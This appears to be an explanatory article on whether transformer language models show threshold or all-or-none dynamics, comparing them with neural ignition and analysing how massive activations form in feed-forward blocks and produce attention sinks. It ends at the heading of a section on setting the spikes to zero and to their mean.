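# Threshold and all-or-none dynamics inside transformer language models

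## What an all-or-none event in a transformer would be

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It turns text into long lists of numbers, changes those numbers through a series of layers, and ends with a probability for every word or word-fragment that could come next. Much of this happens gradually, but some changes are abrupt. A few values can grow to hundreds of times the size of their neighbours ("massive activations"), an ambiguous input can settle into one reading, and a model that reasons in writing can reach a point after which its answer no longer changes. People who study such jumps borrow the terms "threshold", "all-or-none", "ignition" and "phase transition" from neuroscience and physics. These terms imply more than a fast change, and checking whether they apply takes some knowledge of how a transformer works.

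### From text to the next token

A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatchLens* that "Colosseum" becomes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The transformer then replaces each token with a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers.

Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the original token vector, and every layer adds its output to it. What one layer adds stays in the vector until another layer adds its negative. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out this view in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position.

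A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. It has several heads working in parallel, and each head computes a query, a key and a value vector for every position. The match between one position's query and another's key gives a score, and a mask restricts each position to itself and earlier positions. Softmax then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. This yields positive weights that sum to one, whether or not any of the tokens is relevant. Because the scores are exponentiated, a score 5 higher than another gets about 148 times the weight. The head's output is the weighted mix of the values, or softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V in the notation of *Machine Learning* (2025), where d is the length of a key.

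The second part, the feed-forward block, works on each position separately. In the original transformer of *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), it computes max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂, widening the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048 and narrowing it again. The "max" is a threshold because a unit outputs zero until its input passes zero. Many later models use smoother functions, but the block still contains thousands of small nonlinear units. Finding thresholds somewhere in a transformer is therefore unsurprising. A claim of all-or-none dynamics has to show that some larger event, one with a meaning or a consequence, behaves like a threshold.

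Before each part of a layer, a normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size. *Weight Patching* (2026) writes the attention half of a layer as Z′ = Z + Attn(Norm(Z)). The layer computes attention on the rescaled copy and adds the result to the unscaled vector. Doubling the whole vector therefore has almost no effect on the next block, but one enormous entry makes all the others smaller after rescaling.

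After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into one score, or logit, per vocabulary entry, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A program picks the next token, either the most likely one or a random draw, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Many models write out their reasoning before an answer, in what is called a chain of thought, and each token of it becomes input for everything after it.

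### Two kinds of time

Whether a change in a transformer is sudden depends on whether we measure it across the layers of a single pass or across the sequence of tokens. A change between two layers is a different event from a change between two sentences of reasoning, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

A change could amplify itself in different ways within a forward pass and across tokens. Within a pass, each layer runs once, in order, so a change could grow with depth only if each layer enlarged what the previous one added. Across tokens there is a loop, because each output token becomes part of the input to the next pass. Attention also lets a later position draw on the internal state of an earlier one, but only at the same or a greater depth. A result that first forms in the top layers can therefore return to the bottom layers only as a written token.

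In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on research at Anthropic, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) count a transformer's lack of self-sustaining loops as a key difference from the brain. They suggest that depth and successive tokens may each partly make up for it.

### Ignition in the brain

The comparison with the brain depends on *ignition*, a late, sudden, self-amplifying burst of activity that spreads across many brain regions and lasts. In Dehaene and Naccache's account, a stimulus that crosses into awareness sets off this burst, while a weaker stimulus produces only a local wave that soon dies out. Ignition is a central prediction of the global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that people are conscious of whatever information the brain is broadcasting widely at that moment.

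Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007) measured the threshold for conscious access in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*. Twelve volunteers saw a digit for 16 milliseconds, followed by a mask of letters that appeared 16 to 100 milliseconds after the digit's onset. They then rated the digit's visibility on a near-continuous scale. Longer delays made the digit easier to see, but most of the change came between 33 and 66 milliseconds, with an average threshold of 43.9 milliseconds. The ratings also fell into two clusters, one at "not seen" and one at maximum visibility.

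Scalp electrodes recorded no such jump in the early brain response. Some early waves barely changed with the delay and others grew with it, but only a late wave, starting at about 270 milliseconds, followed the S-shaped curve of the reports. When the delay was held at 50 milliseconds, the stimulus was the same on every trial, but participants reported "seen" on some trials and "not seen" on others. Brain activity on the two kinds of trial was alike at first and differed only in that late window.

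Even here "all-or-none" is a little too strong. Unseen digits also produced a weak version of the late wave, and Dehaene says in his 2026 lecture *L'ignition, une signature cérébrale de l'accès à la conscience* that the clean separation holds only to a first approximation. Del Cul and colleagues note that their result is a correlation. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025), a preregistered study of 256 people, found a general lack of the ignition that global neuronal workspace theory predicts when a stimulus disappears. Still, each part of the definition can be measured separately, so it is a usable template even if the theory is wrong.

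### Four tests

Carried over to a language model, the template gives four tests.

1. Steepness. As the input changes in small, even steps, the response stays nearly flat, rises sharply over a short stretch, and flattens again.
2. Two peaks. At the input level where the response turns, individual cases fall into a low group and a high group, with few in between.
3. Self-amplification, or at least persistence. The change drives its own further growth or, in the weaker version, outlasts its cause.
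4. Causal effect. Altering the quantity alters what the model then writes or does.

An event can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, a value might jump in an all-or-none way but have no effect on the model's answer.

The two-peak test is needed because an average can hide whether individual trials are all-or-none. In *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing* (2021), Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues compared three models of how the brain responds as a stimulus gets stronger: a straight line, a curve that bends but stays graded on every trial, and a fork in which each trial goes either high or low. The bent curve and the fork can have the same S-shaped average, but near the threshold the fork mixes high and low trials, so variability between trials rises sharply. When 20 people listened for vowels in noise, the variability in their early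 brain responses was flat or rose steadily with loudness. From roughly 250 to 300 milliseconds on, it peaked around the threshold of hearing.

This test is harder to apply to a transformer because the same text gives the same activations on every run, apart from rounding, so repeating a trial produces no variation. The variation has to come from many prompts that are equally ambiguous, noise added to the activations, or repeated random draws of the written tokens. Random draws are the weakest of these sources. If a model gives "Yes" and "No" a probability of 50% each, the outcomes form two groups simply because there are two possible answers. Sergent and colleagues had the same problem, since variability in a two-choice task always peaks when each choice is made half the time, so they used a continuous rating of audibility instead. The equivalent of that rating in a model is a continuous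 internal quantity.

*Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness* (2005), by Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux, illustrates self-amplification with a simulated network of cortical neurons. The network ignited only when its long-distance feedback connections were in place. Without them, activity lasted only in proportion to the stimulus.

Persistence across layers is not enough to show an all-or-none event in a transformer, because whatever a layer adds to the residual stream persists by default. Growth is stronger evidence. Suppose two runs differ by 0.2 in some quantity at layer 10. If each of the next ten layers adds the same amount to both, the gap at layer 20 is still 0.2. If each layer instead multiplies the quantity by 1.5, the gap grows to about 11.5. Such growth separates similar cases, and with a ceiling and a floor it would produce a distribution with two peaks.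 The natural test is to change the quantity slightly at one layer and measure whether later layers amplify, preserve or erase the change.

### How a smooth quantity can look like a switch

The steepness test has a trap of its own, and it is purely arithmetical. The log-odds of an outcome are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternative. Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. If L stands for the log-odds, the probability is the logistic function

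p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᴸ).

When a model chooses between two tokens, L is exactly the difference between their logits, because softmax over two options reduces to this formula. Now let L rise in equal steps of 1.1, as it might if each layer, or each sentence of reasoning, contributed the same amount of evidence for "Yes":

| Log-odds of "Yes" | Probability of "Yes" | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| −4.4 | 1% | No |
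| −3.3 | 4% | No |
| −2.2 | 10% | No |
| −1.1 | 25% | No |
| 0 | 50% | tie |
| 1.1 | 75% | Yes |
| 2.2 | 90% | Yes |
| 3.3 | 96% | Yes |
| 4.4 | 99% | Yes |

As the log-odds rise from −2.2 to 2.2, the probability climbs by 80 percentage points. The next 2.2 units add fewer than nine. A plot of the probability shows a slow start, a rapid rise and a plateau, while a plot of only the most likely answer shows a single step. Both patterns appear even though the log-odds rise at a constant rate.

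This happens in real models. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether various statements were things it would say. Before each question they placed up to 128 worked examples answered in the style of some persona, such as a psychopathic or a nihilistic one. They also pushed the model's activations towards or away from the persona, with adjustable strength. The persona took over abruptly as examples accumulated, and a small change in either control near the crossing point could flip the behaviour. But a plain sum described the results:

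log-odds = a·m + b + γN¹⁻ᵅ,

where m is the strength of the push, N the number of examples, and the other letters constants fitted to the data. Its predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98 on data left out of the fit. It also predicted how many examples would tip the model over, with a correlation of 0.97. The authors speak of distinct phases with a boundary between them, which is a fair description of the behaviour. It isn't evidence of a threshold inside the model beyond the logistic curve itself.

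Plotting log-odds avoids this problem. If they rise steadily with the input, the logistic function accounts for the apparent switch. If they jump, the switch needs another explanation. The input's units also matter. The sum above is a straight line only when plotted against N raised to a power, and Sergent and colleagues make the same point about decibels. Two peaks in the probabilities can also mislead. If the log-odds of a hundred prompts form one broad hump from −6 to 6, their probabilities will pile up near 0% and 100% and look like two groups. The test for two peaks should therefore also use log-odds or the activations themselves.

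### Reading and changing activations

Most of the evidence on such events comes from a few standard methods, and researchers can easily claim too much from any of them. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) distinguish observing that two things occur together from changing one and observing the other. They checked 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the method had established.

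The logit lens takes the unembedding matrix, which normally applies only after the last layer, and applies it to the residual stream at an earlier layer to produce a ranking of tokens for that depth. A token that leads at layer 10 may lose its place later, as Lincroft and colleagues warn, and information that the model relies on may never reach the top of the ranking. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) attributes the lens's often gibberish readings of early layers to its assumption that all layers use the same coordinates. That paper's Jacobian lens and an older variant, the tuned lens, correct for this with a separate conversion for each layer, as *MicroLens* (2026) describes. The logit lens can mislead a search for thresholds because a word that appears suddenly at layer 20 may have been present since layer 12 in a form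 the lens could not detect, and because a chart of top-ranked tokens shows a step even when one token overtakes another gradually.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a layer's activations with known labels, such as whether the model refused or answered each prompt. If the probe predicts refusal on new prompts, information about refusal is present at that layer. Joshi and colleagues stress that this does not show that the model uses the information, since an earlier feature could drive both the activations and the refusal. Probes can also fail on prompts unlike those in the training set. Most probes pass their score through a logistic function, which makes the output saturate as the table shows, so it is better to plot the raw score.

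Activation patching goes further by changing an activation and observing the effect on the output. Lincroft and colleagues use the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". They run the Eiffel Tower prompt and save its activations, then run the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by one from the first run. If the output changes to "Paris", that activation was enough to change the answer. In their demonstration, patching in the layer-20 state at "Tower" changed the output to "Paris", although the logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third for that state.

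The direction of activation patching determines what it tests, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Copying an activation from a run with the behaviour into a run without it tests whether the activation is sufficient. Copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. Suppose a unit responds only when two inputs arrive together, which is a simple threshold. Restoring either input alone does nothing, so the sufficiency test misses both, while breaking either one stops the response. If either input alone is enough, the results reverse. Backup components can also compensate for a damaged one; in a case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, they made up about 70% of the loss. A patching result holds only for the kind of prompts the researcher chose, and a patched activation may not fit its new context. *From Approximation to Emergence*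 (2026) therefore calls for several interventions that agree, with patching restoring the behaviour, removal destroying it, and both results holding on new examples.

Steering adds a chosen vector, multiplied by an adjustable strength, to the model's activations. The vector is often the average activation on prompts with some property minus the average on prompts without it. Because the strength can be raised in small steps, steering provides the graded input that the steepness test needs, and it also tests causal effect. Steering can show that the vector controls the behaviour without showing that the model ordinarily relies on that direction, which may mix several concepts or act through a mechanism the model never uses without steering. Bigelow and colleagues found that the orderly relation between strength and behaviour broke down when the strength became too large, probably because the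 activations had left their normal range. A sudden change at extreme strength is therefore poor evidence of a threshold in normal operation.

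## Weight analysis: how massive activations switch on

Massive activations are among the sharpest changes inside a language model. They appear without steering on almost any text, at the same depth and in the same few channels (entries in the residual stream's vector). Their immediate cause is a small set of trained weights, so researchers can explain much of the jump with algebra on those weights and then check the result against the activations.

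### The discovery

Mingjie Sun, Chen and colleagues described and named the phenomenon in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). They fed short sentences to Llama-2-7B and looked at the residual stream in a middle layer. Of roughly 40,000 values, at most four were much larger than the rest. The largest was about 2,000, or 10,000 times the median of 0.2. They loosely define an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median.

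In Llama-2-7B the massive values were always in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Llama-2-13B had them only at the first token, while Mixtral-8x7B also had them at other punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of". The values hardly changed from text to text. Across 100 long passages, the largest in Llama-2-13B averaged −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of 14.6, or about 1% of the average, whereas an activation of ordinary size varied by more than its own average.

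Two years later Shangwen Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, listed five properties that recur across models and prompts:

1. Massive activations occur only in the intermediate layers.
2. They occupy only a few channels.
3. Those channels always spike together.
4. The ratios between the channels' values stay almost fixed.
5. Only a few tokens have them.

### Rise, plateau and fall

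Shangwen Sun and colleagues followed the three largest channels through the depth of several models and found the same course each time. One or two early "step-up" blocks add enormous values to the residual stream. The values then stay nearly level through most of the network, until one or a few late "step-down" blocks add values of about the same size and opposite sign, which cancels them. The paper numbers the attention and feed-forward halves of each layer separately; converted to layers, its results for four models are:

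| Model | Layers | Step-up | Step-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 2 (feed-forward) | 31 (feed-forward) |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 4 (feed-forward) | 39 (feed-forward), 40 (attention) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 4 and 5 (feed-forward) | 27 (feed-forward), 28 (attention) |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 7 (feed-forward) | 35 and 36 (feed-forward) |

Feed-forward blocks produce every step-up in the table. In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) had already compared each intermediate quantity in the first three layers of Llama-3-8B and found that the extreme values first appear in the widened vector inside layer 2's feed-forward block. The jump also comes early in much deeper models, at layer 4 of 80 in Llama-3-70B and layer 6 of 126 in Llama-3.1-405B.

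The long plateau is typical of transformers that use ordinary attention in every layer. Some newer hybrid models use it in only a fraction of their layers and use linear attention in the rest. Linear attention keeps a fixed-size running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, found that spikes in these hybrids peak just before each ordinary attention layer and can fall away in between. In one family of 1.3-billion-parameter models, activations between the peaks averaged 18% of peak height when one layer in twelve used ordinary attention, and 78% when one in three did. The same pattern appeared in public models such as Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear.

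### The feed-forward block as a quadratic amplifier

The feed-forward block in these models differs from the one in the original transformer. Each of its units computes two weighted sums of the input and multiplies them together. Let h be the normalised input, gᵢ and uᵢ the two weight vectors of unit i, and wₖᵢ the weight from unit i to output channel k. The output in channel k is then

yₖ = Σᵢ wₖᵢ · SiLU(gᵢ·h) · (uᵢ·h), with SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

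SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves large negative ones close to zero. It turns 5 into 4.97 and −5 into −0.03.

Shangwen Sun and colleagues measured what SiLU does to spike tokens in the step-up and step-down blocks of Llama-2-7B, and found that it changes their values very little. If we leave it out, each unit is a plain product of two sums, and the output becomes

yₖ ≈ Σᵢ wₖᵢ (gᵢ·h)(uᵢ·h) = hᵀUₖh, where Uₖ = Σᵢ wₖᵢ gᵢuᵢᵀ.

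The result is a single number, so transposing the matrix does not change it. We can therefore replace Uₖ with the symmetric matrix Sₖ = ½(Uₖ + Uₖᵀ). A symmetric matrix has perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which it only multiplies by a number, the eigenvalue. With unit eigenvectors sⱼ and eigenvalues λⱼ, the output is a weighted sum of squares:

hᵀSₖh = Σⱼ λⱼ(sⱼ·h)².

In the spike channels of Llama-2-7B, one eigenvalue is orders of magnitude larger than the rest, so its term dominates and yₖ ≈ λ(s·h)². This comes from a few units that have unusually large output weights to the spike channels. Their gᵢ and uᵢ are almost parallel, so multiplying the two sums amounts to squaring one of them.

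Normalisation fixes the length of h at √d, where d is the number of channels, once we fold its learned scale factors into the weights. If θ is the angle between h and s, then s·h = √d cos θ, and

yₖ ≈ λ · d · cos²θ.

The last line of the paper's derivation is misprinted as λ√d cos θ, which omits the square on cos θ. The square appears in the line before it and in the restatement in *Which the Eye Fears* by Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026). With the square, doubling the alignment quadruples the output, and λ alone determines the sign of the spike. Without it, the output would grow in proportion to the alignment and change sign when the input reverses.

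The factor d, which is 4,096 in Llama-2-7B, explains the size of the spikes. An input pointing in a random direction has an average cos²θ of 1/d, so its output is about λ. With a cosine of 0.5 the output is 1,024λ, and with perfect alignment it is 4,096λ. A block that has little effect on most tokens can therefore add thousands to a token whose input points in the right direction.

The formula also explains several of the five properties. The matrices Uₖ are unusually large only for a few channels, and only in the step-up and step-down blocks. In Llama-2-7B, the spike channels share nearly the same direction s, so a token aligned with s activates them all at once, in proportions set by their eigenvalues.

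That shared direction may not be universal. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues trained their own models of up to 2.56 billion parameters and examined the amplifier closely in one with 1.28 billion. The directions for its massive channels were hardly more alike than those for ordinary channels, with typical cosines of 0.53 and 0.46 respectively. The massive channels differed in having a much larger λ, but it was still only 0.39 of the overall size of Sₖ (the square root of the sum of all squared eigenvalues). That is well above the 0.04 of a random matrix but short of the near-total dominance that the formula assumes. The models were small and trained on only 5 billion tokens of text, so the difference may come from scale or training. For now, the explanation for why the channels spike together rests mainly on evidence from the larger pretrained models.

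### Why the first token triggers it

Almost any token will spike if it comes first. Shangwen Sun and colleagues placed every entry of a model's vocabulary at the start of a sequence, and over 98% of them spiked in each of seven models. In Llama-2-7B, 31,887 of 32,000 spiked. Most of those that didn't were rare characters whose vectors had barely changed from their starting values during training. The tokens that spiked in first position rarely did so at later positions.

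This happens because the attention mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so softmax gives it a weight of exactly 1 in every head. Attention then reduces to multiplying the token's vector by the same matrix for every prompt. In trained models, that matrix turns the vector towards the trigger direction s.

Full stops and line breaks can reach the same state through a different mechanism. Their vectors align with the learned scale factors of the normalisation step, which makes them unusually large after normalisation. In many early attention heads, the token then attends mostly to itself, whatever came before it, so these heads process it much like a first token.

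The two routes can interact. In a test by Oh and colleagues, Mistral-7B spiked at the first full stop but not at the first word. When they put the model's start-of-text token at the front, that token spiked and the full stop no longer did. When they inserted the token after the full stop instead, both spiked.

### A rival account: one controlling channel

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute part of this explanation. They argue that a single channel of the input to the step-up block controls the spike, and that SiLU does change the values for spike tokens in most models. They compared the gate sums before and after SiLU for the first token. If SiLU did nothing, both the cosine between the two and the ratio of their lengths would be 1. Their six models gave these results, along with the controlling channel in each and the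 sign it needs:

| Model | Layer | Controlling channel | Sign | Cosine | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2 | 310 | + | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 2 | 717 | + | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | 894 | + | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 3 | 2 | − | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 5 | 4626 | − | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 1395 | − | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that the earlier assumption roughly holds only in Llama-2-7B, the model Shangwen Sun and colleagues used for their derivation. The count of one model in six depends on the cutoff, since DeepSeek-R1-8B comes close. The assumption clearly fails for the two Qwen-based models at the bottom.

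Their replacement is a theorem about what happens when one input channel becomes large. Let x be the value in that channel and hold all the others fixed. Each of a unit's two sums is then x times a weight, plus a constant. As x grows, the constants matter less and less. If the unit's gate weight for the channel is positive, SiLU leaves the gate sum almost unchanged and the unit's product grows as x². If the gate weight is negative, SiLU moves the product towards zero. The whole output is therefore

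y(x) = x²·y* + o(x²) as x → +∞,

where y* is a fixed vector that depends only on the weights and o(x²) stands for terms that grow more slowly than x². A matching result holds as x goes to −∞, but there the units with negative gate weights are the ones that grow, so y* is a different vector. A unit that produces the spike on one side of zero drops out on the other, which is why each model's controlling channel works in only one direction.

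The theorem applies to every channel of every block of this type, so it cannot by itself explain why one channel matters. To find out, Mao and colleagues examined the weights of Llama-3.2-1B, which has 2,048 channels and 8,192 units in each feed-forward block. They computed y* for each channel and found that many units contribute for most channels, but a single unit, number 1417, supplies 99.98% of the total for channel 894, measured by squared coefficients. That unit's output weights are concentrated in the channels where the spike appears.

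The activations match the weight analysis. One test input was five random tokens, starting with the Czech word "stejně". At that first token, channel 894 of the block's input was 8.8, while every other channel was below 2 in absolute value. At the other four tokens, channel 894 was between −0.8 and 1.0. The block's output reached about 400 at the first token and did not spike at the others. Since 8.8² is about 77, the spike is roughly five times the square of the channel's value.

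Mao and colleagues also fed the block random numbers in place of a real token's activations. The output had the familiar spikes when they moved the largest number into channel 894, but not when they moved it into channel 0 or channel 1742. They repeated this with numbers drawn from distributions with more or less extreme values, and the largest output ranged from about 40 to 400.

A large value in channel 894 is therefore enough to cause a spike, but another of their experiments casts doubt on whether it is necessary. They overwrote the channel at the first token of ten real sentences and measured how much attention later tokens gave to that token. The first token normally receives 89% of the attention, making it an "attention sink". Its share stayed at that level with the channel set anywhere from +25 down to −2.5, then fell to about 46% by −7.5. The x² term is zero when the channel is zero,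 so if the channel were the only control, the sink should already have weakened at that point, unless it can survive without the spike.

The constants in the theorem suggest one explanation. In a real first token, the other channels also contribute to the two sums of unit 1417, and they may keep it active until channel 894 is clearly negative. In that case, the trigger would be a direction whose largest component is channel 894, which is close to what Shangwen Sun and colleagues proposed. Testing this would require knowing the spike's size at each setting, but Mao and colleagues show it only at the extremes of +25, where the spike is present, and −25, where it is gone.

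Although their authors disagree, the two accounts share a mechanism in which a feed-forward block multiplies two nearly matching sums and so squares the input's component along some direction. Mao and colleagues add that SiLU makes the response one-sided and that, in several models, a single channel makes up most of that direction. They acknowledge that explaining a few models may require several channels.

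### The layer where the spike forms

Neither formula explains why the first token arrives at the block so well aligned when it did not spike a layer earlier. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) point to the normalisation step just before the feed-forward block, which multiplies each channel by a learned scale factor. In Qwen3-4B, normalisation enlarges the first token about as much as the others through layer 6. At layer 7, the first token's vector is concentrated in the channels with the largest scale factors, and it comes out much larger than the rest. The feed-forward block then amplifies it into a spike.

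Shi and colleagues removed each step from that layer in turn. Without the normalisation, the spike still formed and lasted, but it was much smaller. Without the feed-forward block, the first token's values still rose in the middle layers but then died away with depth. So the feed-forward block is mainly responsible for the spike, and the normalisation mainly sets its size. "A single layer" is a slight simplification, though, because other parts of the network can produce a weaker, temporary rise.

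The layer where the spike appeared did not depend on the text. In Qwen3-4B, it was layer 7 for common-sense questions, mathematics, logic and open-ended writing, with inputs from about 10 tokens to more than 1,000. Several positions that Shi and colleagues report for other models, such as layer 7 in Qwen3-8B, agree with the independent studies, but the results for the Llama 3 family do not. Shi and colleagues place the spike at layer 6 in Llama-3.1-8B and at layer 7 in its instruction-tuned version, whereas Mao and colleagues found it at layer 2 in DeepSeek-R1-8B, which DeepSeek made by further training Llama-3.1-8B. Different criteria for when a spike has "emerged" may explain the disagreement.

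After layer 7, the first token's vector in Qwen3-4B keeps almost the same length and direction through the middle layers. Its direction is also nearly the same across inputs, even though the model has no special start token and the inputs begin with different words. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-2-7B, where the vectors of spike tokens differed before the step-up block but had cosines close to 1 with each other after it. The vector still contains what distinguished the words, but the spike accounts for nearly all of its length.

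Shi and colleagues also saw massive values at the first token in the last two layers but did not explain them. These values may be the cancelling outputs of step-down blocks, which are in the same two layers in Qwen3-8B.

### Applying the four tests

Although a spike that forms in one block is as steep as a change across depth can be, the steepness test is about a gradual rise in the input, and the formulas describe a smooth response to such a rise. A square is nearly flat around zero and then rises faster and faster, with no level at which it switches on. The random-input experiment fits this, since stronger inputs gave larger spikes across a tenfold range. The researchers chose the cutoffs of 100 and 1,000 times the median, and these do not mark a break in the mechanism.

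The next layer's input comes closer to a threshold response, because normalisation caps the spike. Suppose the rest of the token's vector has a length of 20. After normalisation, a single-channel spike of 5 reaches 24% of the highest value that channel can take, a spike of 40 reaches 89%, and a spike of 400 reaches 99.9%. The resulting curve is S-shaped because the square makes it start flat and normalisation makes it level off. In a real model, the spike is so far along the upper flat part of the curve that large changes in its size make almost no difference to the next layer.

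The block's nonlinearity also affects how suddenly the activations rise. When Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained models with purely linear feed-forward blocks, spikes still appeared, but they were smaller and built up over several layers.

The evidence for two peaks is mixed. Mingjie Sun and colleagues list the three largest magnitudes in Llama-2-13B as 1,264, 781 and 51, which leaves a wide gap between the two massive values and the rest. Mixtral-8x7B has no such gap. Its five largest magnitudes are 7,100, 5,296, 1,015, 468 and 303, and its tenth largest is 183. Where there are two clear groups, the inputs to the block may already explain them. Channel 894 was near 9 at the first token and near 0 elsewhere, and even a smooth function would turn those inputs into two groups. A proper test needs many inputs near the point where the response switches on, and ordinary text seems to supply few.

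Spikes pass only the weakest form of the persistence test, because the residual stream keeps them by default. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that the middle blocks' own contributions to the spike channels were typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spikes. Self-amplification would require later layers to respond to the spike by adding to it. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues looked for this in the weights and found that most of the matrices that take input from the residual stream put unusually little weight on the massive channels, while the matrices that add to the stream do not. Later blocks keep adding to the massive channels and slightly tend to reinforce the existing sign, but most of what they add cannot be a response to the spike.

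The separation is incomplete because the feed-forward blocks are not as insensitive to the massive channels as the attention blocks are, which leaves room for weak feedback. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also followed the 1.28-billion-parameter model through training. By step 2,300, the feed-forward blocks were less sensitive to the channels that would become massive than to other channels. The amplifier's strength did not distinguish those channels until step 4,500. This order suggests that the model had little means of correcting the channels before it began to amplify them, though the timing does not establish a cause.

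The spikes causally affect the model's output, but their effect does not vary with the question. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that setting them to zero ruins a model's predictions, whereas fixing them at their average values changes almost nothing. Whether a token triggers a spike also depends mostly on its position or type. The clearest exception is Llama-2-70B, where numerals trigger spikes only in certain contexts, such as dates and years. Monitoring the spikes would therefore detect the start of a text and some of its punctuation, but would provide almost no information about the model's upcoming answer.

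## Training and ablation experiments: what massive activations and attention sinks do

Tokens with massive activations usually also attract most of the attention, which makes them attention sinks. To find out what massive activations and attention sinks do, researchers have overwritten the massive activations in trained models and trained new models in which one or both do not form.

### Why attention needs a sink

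An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that draws a large share of attention whatever its meaning. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) adds a second condition: the token must contribute little to the task, since a word can also attract attention by being useful. Sinks can be very strong. In a 15-billion-parameter model from *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average and 83% in one layer, according to figures quoted by Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*

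Attention sinks are usually explained as a way for a head to add almost nothing to the residual stream when no relevant token is present. Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so the head cannot give every token zero weight. Suppose a head responds to apostrophes, and the 1,001 tokens it can see contain none. If every token gets the same score, the head adds the average of 1,001 unrelated value vectors to the residual stream, which is noise. If the first token instead scores 10 higher than the others, it takes about 96% of the weight. Sink tokens typically have very short value vectors, so the head's output shrinks to roughly 4% of that average.

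*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax models need sinks for a task in which they must output the mean of the earlier tokens when a trigger appears and zero everywhere else. In a one-layer model, the error can approach zero only if the attention weight on a fixed sink token approaches 1 at every position without a trigger. For deeper models, the paper proves only that at least one layer must have a sink at some position without a trigger. Models trained with ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to one, solved the same task without sinks. The paper also points to a head in a real language model that responds to an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token.

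The attention sink also depends on the training objective. Rizwan and colleagues trained a transformer of about one million parameters to find a value hidden among filler symbols. The first token received 31.6% of the attention when they scored the model's predictions at every position, but only 4.9% when they scored just the final answer. In the second case, most positions had no prediction to get right, so a noisy output there did no harm. Accuracy was about the same, at 32.0% and 33.3%, although picking a value from the text at random would have scored 25%.

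*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* describes the purpose differently, as preventing tokens from mixing too much. The two descriptions are compatible, because a head that attends to the sink mixes almost nothing into the current token.

### How a spike becomes a sink

In Llama-2-7B, attention falls mostly on the spike tokens from layer 3 onwards, immediately after the spikes form. Shangwen Sun and colleagues traced the steps between the formation of the spikes and the concentration of attention on those tokens.

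1. Normalisation rescales the token's vector to a length of √d, which is 64 in this model. The two spike channels average 2,556.8 and −1,507.0, and together they account for nearly all of the length. They come out at about 55 and −33, while an ordinary value of 0.2 comes out at 0.004.
2. The ratio between the spike channels is almost fixed, so every spike token ends up with nearly the same normalised vector, whatever the word.
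3. Each head multiplies this vector by its key matrix. Only the rows for the spike channels have much effect, so the resulting keys vary in just one or two dimensions and hardly change from text to text.
4. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this constant key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens. The spike token gets the highest score and becomes a sink. In other heads the queries are about equally close to both, and no sink forms.

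Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that attention scores between ordinary tokens were often negative and scores for spike tokens slightly positive. Softmax amplified this modest gap, so spike tokens received most of the attention. A spike token's value vector is also nearly constant, so the head adds almost the same vector at every later position. A constant that a neural network layer adds regardless of its input is called a bias, and Sun and colleagues concluded that the spikes let the model store biases that its attention layers otherwise lack.

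The spikes vary little, and normalisation also removes much of that variation. In Llama-2-7B, both channels vary from text to text by about 5.5% of their average. If they rise and fall together, as the fixed ratio implies, the normalised vector stays the same.

### Setting the spikes to zero and to their mean

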